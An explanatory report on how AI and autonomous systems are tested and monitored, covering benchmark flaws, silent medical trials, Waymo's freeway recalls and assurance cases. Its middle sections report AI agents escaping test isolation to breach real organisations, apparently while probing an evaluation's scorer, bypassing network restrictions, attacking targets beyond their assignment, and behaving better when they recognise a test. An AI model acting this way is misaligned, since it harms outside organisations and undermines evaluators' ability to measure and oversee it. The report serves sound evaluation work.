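In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores from the same day: 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that the model can still consult.

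An agent that loses track of what it tried ten moves ago will repeat its mistakes, so a harness that manages this record well can make the difference between a failed run and a successful one. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models from different companies. For a buyer who will use the model with OpenAI's features, the score obtained with those features is more relevant. If the fire service tests its agent in one harness and deploys it in another, it will not have tested the system it is using.

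The scoring program can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects and scores an agent's solution by running tests on it. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the collection. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84 per cent.

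OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse because a faulty test may accept the original programmer's solution and reject an equally good one, so a model that remembers the original can beat one that works out its own. The benchmark had been a standard test for coding agents for well over a year when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

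### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several tests of AI agents' hacking skills harmed or reached organisations that were not involved in the tests. In the most serious known case, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack by then.

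METR investigated separately and published its findings in August. The test was supposed to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal its answers. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

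Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Testers had treated the environments as closed when they were open to the outside. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

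OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, during training rather than testing, when an agent got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

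Apart from METR's investigation, most of this evidence comes from the companies that made the mistakes, and they may have missed or not disclosed other incidents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) treat the July disclosures as symptoms of a wider problem, which is that testers mostly improvise and have few engineering standards to follow.

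Running many agents at once makes a small gap in their isolation dangerous. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and they work independently, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of 1,200 will find it. If the agents can communicate, one that finds it can tell the others. A team should therefore verify its isolation before the test, for the same reason that the fire service verifies the drone's motor cut-off. It also needs a record of outgoing traffic that the agents cannot alter, and someone to read it, because otherwise the team may not learn of a breach until the victim reports it.

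The UK AI Security Institute has shown that this kind of behaviour can be measured in a closed environment without endangering anyone. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment through software they depended on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates might be lower with the filters on, but developers who know the unfiltered rate can judge how much they are relying on the filters.

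### When a model recognises the test

Invented names, empty inboxes and unusually tidy tasks can enable a model to recognise a test, and it may then behave better than it would in real use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 5 per cent of tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four out of five tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 5 per cent.

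According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed similarly on most tests of whether they act as intended. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline, because the newer model's results are probably more misleading. That is plausible, though signs of recognition do not establish that the model changed its behaviour. The problem is another drawback of isolating test environments, since a closed copy is usually easier to recognise than a live system.

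### The Pentagon's harness and NIST's hidden data

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies asked companies to propose a harness that could test any supplier's AI. Michael Peck reports in Military Times that the harness must simulate failing networks under controlled, repeatable conditions and run automated attacks on the models. It must also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, as the firefighters' exercise did with the drone. ExecutiveGov adds that the project, called Mystic Depot, includes methods for writing benchmarks at unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. The benchmarks must be hard to game and adapt as models change.

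The notice rules out any systematic advantage for particular suppliers or designs. The ARC scores show how a neutral harness could mislead the department. A model might score 63 per cent in that harness when the supplier's own software would bring it close to 100, and the department might then reject a system that works. The department might also accept a system that doesn't work, if the supplier's software fails on a poor network. Running each candidate in both the neutral harness and the supplier's software would reveal these differences, but it would require more testing.

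The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to build test environments. METR typically needs one to two weeks to test a model even on tasks it has already built, largely because equipment breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. With a shared harness, each project would not have to build its own, but somebody would still have to write the missions and decide what counts as success.

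In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data undisclosed addresses one fault in SWE-bench Verified, because a model cannot have memorised unpublished problems. It does not fix faulty scoring, and outsiders will find it harder to spot bad tests they cannot see. NIST could reduce that risk by having independent experts audit the questions in confidence.

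### Borrowing a cyber training range

The armed forces already own networks in which people practise defending computers. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes taking an AI tool to one of them during Cyber Yankee, a two-week National Guard exercise. The network had about 1,500 virtual machines and over 300 participants. A separate team attacked four defending teams, each with about 200 machines, most of which ran programs that imitate office workers. Every third year the exercise extends to a real water-treatment plant in a derelict town.

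A trial like this provides what a hastily built copy lacks, including opponents who adapt and colleagues who have other things to do. Unplanned connection faults also cut off the tool's data several times, which taught the researchers something about how it would work in practice. The trial also revealed an unplanned use for the tool, whose compressed records are small enough to send over satellite links too slow for ordinary logs. One operator suggested applying the same analysis to the processes that run inside a computer.

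But the tool was a sensor that only recorded traffic, so the trial is weak evidence that the range could safely hold an agent that takes actions. The exercise would also be a small experiment. With four defending teams, two could work with an agent and two without, and a difference between the pairs might only reflect who was on them. Between exercises, a team could reset the machines and run an agent hundreds of times against scripted attackers, then test only the best versions against human opponents.

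### Agents in command and control

Military command is a harder setting because agents there would work with each other and with officers who act on their advice. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices to see whether existing methods could deliver that kind of testing. They identified eight assumptions behind those methods and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

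An agent's output at one step becomes its input at the next, which weakens the assumption that repeated trials reveal how much a system's output varies. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task is free of errors only 61 per cent of the time. The agent may correct an error or build the rest of the plan on it, so the accuracy of single steps is a poor guide to performance on the whole task. An agent with a memory can also behave differently in June than in May, even if nobody has changed its software, so testers can't assume that the system stays the same between tests.

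Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. For the fire service's agent, the claim could cover only two training sites and a fixed budget, with separate software blocking any payment above that budget. Testers would score the whole sequence of actions as well as the final booking, so an agent that got its date by cancelling a school visit would fail, even though it would pass a check of the calendar alone. They would also report how much the results vary between runs and specify when a result expires, such as when a new tool is added. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service.

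These proposals are based on published practice and expert interviews, not on trials of an agent in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues also do not assess how well officers can supervise agents, because measuring that requires experiments with people. A command staff that followed every proposal would still need to find out whether a tired officer with forty recommendations to review would notice a bad one.

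## Testing in service and judging whether the evidence is enough

Whether a tired officer or fire crew notices a bad recommendation becomes clear only when people use the system for real work. An organisation can gather this evidence in stages and limit the harm at each one. It first runs the system on live inputs without using the output, then lets people use the output under supervision, then releases the system in a few places, and finally releases it widely. A plan for the search drone might look like this, with invented limits:

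| Stage | Entry condition | What the service measures | What triggers a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The drone passed its flight tests, and the software runs on live video | Share of the people found by crews that the detector also marked; lost inputs; searches outside the envelope | Recall more than 10 points below the test result |
| Supervised use | Silent results within the limit; trained crews | Time to find people with and without the drone; errors that crews catch and miss | Crews miss more than a fifth of planted errors |
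| Limited release | Crews find people at least as fast with the drone as without it | Failures in each condition; near misses; spot checks | One dangerous event, or three failures of the same kind |
| Wider release | 300 searches at two stations without a dangerous event | The same, split by place and software version; drift alarms | A fault that returns after a repair |

The fire service should set the limits in the last column before the first stage begins. Once it has bought twenty drones and trained the crews, it will find three failures of the same kind easier to explain away.

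### Silent trials

The service can start by running the detector on video from drones that its crews already fly by hand. A computer stores the alarms without showing them to anyone, so a false alarm cannot mislead a crew.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a medical model that would have been useless without this stage. The model predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC (area under the curve, the measure the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model) was 0.90 in earlier tests but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients in the silent trial. The trial's researchers found that the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they addressed these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

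In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) set their limits before the trial began. Their model, EAGLE, examines images of lung tumours for signs of an EGFR gene mutation that affects which drug a patient gets first. Hospitals often check for the mutation with a rapid test, but it uses up tissue needed for slower, more accurate sequencing. With EAGLE, doctors could skip the rapid test when the model's score was very low or very high.

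The researchers first tried the model on 765 earlier cases. Its AUC was 0.90 on samples from the original tumour but only 0.76 on samples from places the cancer had spread to, so they limited the trial to original tumours. They then chose the score thresholds. With the most aggressive pair, doctors would need 43 per cent fewer rapid tests, and 95.2 per cent of negative results would be correct, compared with 95.4 per cent for the rapid test alone. In the live trial the AUC was 0.89, close to the earlier 0.90. Sequencing provided the ground truth two to three weeks after each biopsy.

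The silent trial by Campanella and colleagues shows how many rapid tests doctors could have skipped, but not whether they would have trusted the model enough to skip them or whether the tissue saved would have led to better treatment. A silent trial therefore cannot establish real-world clinical utility, which Campanella and colleagues say their results demonstrate.

A silent trial should also record practical problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring missing data, delays and how often the model is run on patients it was not designed for. The trial should also last long enough for conditions to vary. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covered 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months, and its researchers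 scored the model month by month. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, there is no formal guidance for silent trials in health care, so a buyer should ask what a supplier means by the term.

At this stage, the fire service has a rare chance to estimate how many people both the crews and the detector missed, because they search without influencing each other. Suppose crews find 40 people and the detector marks 36, 30 of whom the crews also found. The detector marked three-quarters of the people the crews found. If it also marked three-quarters of everyone present, there were 36 / 0.75 = 48 people. The crews and the detector found 46 between them, so about two were missed by both. The true number missed is probably higher, since smoke that hides a person from the crew tends to hide them from the detector too.

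### What silent trials cannot show

The drone's route planner can also run while a human pilot flies, proposing moves that the pilot never sees. But the video follows the pilot's route, so once the planner would have flown elsewhere, the video is no more useful than stored images. If the planner and pilot disagree every two minutes on average, a half-hour flight provides about 15 short comparisons but no complete mission flown by the planner.

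A silent trial also cannot show how people and surroundings react to a system's actions. A low-flying drone may blow dust over a survivor or drown out a cry for help. A driverless car that brakes sharply may be hit from behind, but a silent trial would miss this because the system does not control the brakes. In hospitals, *TRIAGE* lists alert fatigue, extra workload and automation bias (accepting a machine's answer without enough checking) as harms a system can introduce when it influences decisions.

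Silent running also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses it for hospital alarms, where researchers may hold a useful warning that the doctor cannot see. The fire service could have someone outside the crew check the stored alarms after each street and send the crew back if an image clearly shows a person. Acting on these alarms would make the measurement slightly worse, but that is better than leaving someone in the rubble.

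### Supervised use

Before anyone acts on the output, the team should test the system on inputs it will probably handle badly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires these stress tests before a model leaves the silent stage, and gives scans badly distorted by metal implants as an example. For the drone, such inputs might be images taken through a scratched lens or of a street full of smouldering mattresses.

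During supervised use, the fire service should compare people working with and without the system. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* suggests measuring changed decisions, review time, additional investigations and errors with real consequences. The service can also plant errors during exercises. If it falsely marks 50 streets as clear and crews question only 35 of them, they miss 30 per cent. That is over the limit in the plan, so the service should return to the silent stage and redesign the display or the training.

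The developer should also log every intervention by the crew and work out, usually in simulation, what would have happened without it. A drone with no crashes in 100 supervised flights looks much less ready if the crew took over 12 times and the drone would otherwise have hit a wall on eight of those flights.

California uses similar stages for self-driving cars. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A company's cars could easily cover that distance without hurting anyone and still be much worse than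 human drivers, so the minimum only screens out cars with frequent faults.

### Waymo's release onto freeways

Waymo's freeway service shows how a release can expose a fault, and how hard it is to know whether a repair has worked. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. Its cars had a record of fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that record came from surface streets and was weak evidence about freeways. By May 2026 the service covered freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

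That month Waymo suspended freeway rides. Its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports. The company recalled the fleet in June to change the software and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fault recurred in Waymo's cars, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. A new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

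A limit of three failures of the same kind, like the one in the drone plan, would have ended the service earlier. If the first eight incidents were evenly spaced, the third happened in mid-October, more than three weeks before three cars entered closed lanes on one day. Waymo may have had a different limit, or judged the early incidents too minor to count. But the company had already repaired this fault once, which is a strong reason for a stricter limit after July.

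Outsiders cannot tell how often the repaired software failed. Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have done so 400,000 times in the 40 days to 9 November, and 11 incidents would be about one in 36,000. But if only 1 per cent of those trips through construction zones were on freeways, the freeway rate would be about one in 360. California's 2026 rules, which require broader data reporting according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, might eventually supply the number of freeway trips through construction zones.

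Before its robotaxis can return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By the 3/*p* rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 ends with a car in a closed lane. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which is a return to supervised use.

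A step back can also mean narrowing the conditions in which a system operates. After one of its cars drove into a flooded section of road in April, Waymo stopped its cars from operating in more of the conditions where they might meet floodwater on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction takes effect quickly and shows customers the weakness, so they are less likely to rely on the system where it fails.

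### Monitoring when the truth comes late or never

After release, a hospital that continues sequencing can keep checking EAGLE's predictions against the results, with a delay of a few weeks. A fire service often never learns whether a street that the drone marked clear was empty. It can still monitor proxies, such as the number of alarms per flight or how often crews reject them. Proxies are quick and cheap to collect but can be hard to interpret, because crews may reject fewer alarms when the detector has improved or when they have stopped checking.

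Having a person check a sample of the images provides better evidence. In 100 half-hour flights, the drone might take 175,000 images that raise no alarm. In 5,000 of these, the detector's confidence falls just short of the alarm threshold. A reviewer checks 500 of the 5,000 at random and finds people in ten, which suggests that about 100 of the 5,000 show people the detector missed. The reviewer also checks a random 1,000 of the other 170,000 and finds nobody, but at 95 per cent confidence, as many as about 500 of the 170,000 could still show a person. At 20 seconds an image, the checks take just over eight hours, and they cannot find a survivor whom the reviewer also mistakes for rubble.

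Using a system can also change the outcomes used to score it. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis, an alarm identifies 60 of them early, and treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The hospital then records 70 cases, 30 of them with an early alarm. The alarm's measured recall falls from 60 to 43 per cent because the prevented cases are no longer counted. If the developer retrains the model on those records, it will learn to treat some correct alarms as mistakes. To separate the alarm's accuracy from its effect on patients, the hospital needs to compare patients treated with and without it. *AI as an intervention* recommends causal methods for choosing a model using past records, and prospective evaluation, especially randomised trials, for measuring its effect on patients.

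### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent data with older data and warns when they differ. The fire service might track 20 measures a day, including the brightness of images, the share that are blurred and the detector's average confidence. If each has a 1 per cent chance of crossing its limit on an ordinary day, the service should expect 73 false alarms a year. If real changes cause only two more, staff will soon stop reading the alarms.

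The service could widen the limits until it expects only one false alarm a year. For measures that follow a bell curve, this moves each limit from 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations. But real changes then take longer to detect. If a scratched lens shifts one measure by two standard deviations, detecting it takes about four days on average with the old limits and about four weeks with the wider ones.

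Averaging each measure over a week works better, because random variation between days largely cancels out. The same scratch then shifts the weekly average by more than five of that average's standard deviations. With limits that still allow one false alarm a year, the first full week of flying with the scratch has a 98 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. These figures assume that days are independent, but weather lasts longer than a day, so the service should set the limits from its own records.

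A drift alarm detects changes in a system's inputs, which may not affect its performance. Darker autumn images may set off the alarm even though the people in them are still easy to detect. The alarm may also miss a real failure, such as when a rival's new decoys look exactly like the vehicles a military detector has always found. Someone must therefore investigate each alarm, using labelled samples where possible, and have the authority to take the system out of service.

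Official guidance often doesn't assign that decision to anyone. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an invented AI project and a conventional software project through the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that its core instructions give weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage drift, though supplementary guides fill some of the gaps. The weak guidance may help explain why officials on three of the ten military projects that GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously.

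### Retesting after an update

When the developer replaces the drone's detector, the evidence about the motor cut-off and the proof about braking before a wall still hold, because neither involves the detector. The image scores and flight success rates no longer apply directly. The timing results don't either, since the new detector may run more slowly on the drone's computer. Crew exercises remain useful if the new detector makes the same kinds of errors about as often.

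Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The easiest is to run the same images through both versions and compare the results. Suppose the old detector finds 855 of 1,000 people and the new one finds 870. The gain of 15 could consist of 45 newly found people and 30 newly missed ones. If 18 of those 30 were lying in the open at dusk, the team should fly at dusk before releasing the update. It should also retrain the old detector on its original data with a different random seed, to see how many such changes occur by chance.

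The regression set should include every failure the service has already fixed, the conditions in which an error would do the most harm, and a fresh random sample of ordinary searches. Without the random sample, developers will gradually fit the detector to past failures.

A team can also limit what each update may change. The Pentagon's 2023 workshop report on testing AI describes how the team for the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet aircraft, retrains between flights but keeps most of the aircraft's behaviours fixed. This caution makes sense because no pilot is aboard to disengage the software. Before AI agents first flew the Valkyrie in July 2023, preparation included millions of hours of simulation, flights on the crewed X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests and ground tests, according to an account from Edwards Air Force Base.

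A team that retrains one behaviour out of ten has less to retest and a good idea of where to look when something goes wrong. But the behaviours have to be separate pieces of software, because retraining a single network that controls all ten could change any of them. Even separate behaviours interact. For example, a drone with a more sensitive detector descends for a second look more often, which drains the battery, so the unchanged software for flying home may have to work with less charge than in any test.

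### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the parts of an assurance case and how they fit together. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, lists what a safety case should address and extends the case to monitoring in service. Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate.

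The drone's case might begin with this claim: with software version 7 and a trained crew of two, the drone helps crews find people sooner over open ground and damaged streets, in winds up to 12 metres a second and visibility above 100 metres, without endangering anyone. Five narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope matches the searches the service expects | Search logs, hazard analysis, conditions recorded in the silent trial | The logs include no large earthquake |
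| The drone stops before it hits a wall | Proof of the braking rule, tests of the monitor and range sensor | A patch of thick smoke could hide a wall |
| No more than 11 per cent of missions fail (weakest link) | 10,000 simulated missions, corrected by 200 paired flights | The targets were clean dummies |
| Crews find people sooner with the drone | Exercises with and without it | Crews knew that it was an exercise |
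| The service will notice if the drone gets worse | Spot checks, drift alarms, stored records | Some missed survivors leave no trace |

The third claim rests on the combined estimate of 8 per cent, whose margin of error reaches about 10.5. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate comes from flights over clean dummies. If survivors coated in plaster dust look different, the flight results are misleading, and so is the simulator that the team corrected with them. The same doubt weakens the last two claims. The volunteers in the exercises were also clean, and a person reviewing images may miss a dusty survivor too.

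Writing the case this way shows where more testing would help most. Suppose the team is 70 per cent sure of the third claim and 95 per cent sure of each of the other four. In the worst case the doubts add up, leaving a 50 per cent chance that at least one claim is false. Proving one of the other four would reduce that only to 45 per cent. If flights over volunteers covered in dust made the team 90 per cent sure of the third claim, it would fall to 30 per cent. These percentages are judgements, so they are more useful for choosing the next test than for deciding whether to release the drone.

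Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes a strong example. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they missed the fire hazard.

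Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) reply more directly in *Eliminative Argumentation*. In their method, a team lists the reasons each claim might be false and becomes more confident only as evidence eliminates them. The column of doubts in the drone's table is a simple version of this. The method addresses much of Leveson's objection, but a team that wants its drone approved can still leave out the doubts it doesn't know how to remove. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore add to the list, with enough time and access to the records to do it properly.

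### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer does not have to accept or reject the whole claim. If the evidence covers only daylight and clear air, the reviewer can approve the drone for those conditions and ask for more tests before crews use it in smoke. Before accepting any system as tested, the reviewer should ask:

- Is the version that people will use the one that the team tested, on the same equipment and with the same tools around it?
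- Who set the operating envelope, and did anyone exclude conditions after seeing the results?
- How many independent trials support each stated failure rate, and what rate could they still have missed?
- Did the developer have access to the test data, or take part in scoring?
- How well did the simulator predict live tests that nobody had used to tune it?
- Have typical users worked with the system when they were tired and busy, and did they do better than without it?
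- Which failures would nobody notice in use, and who is looking for them?
- What result would make the organisation withdraw or restrict the system, and who can order that without asking the project's leader?
- Which parts of the evidence will the next update invalidate?
- What did the team try that it expected to fail?
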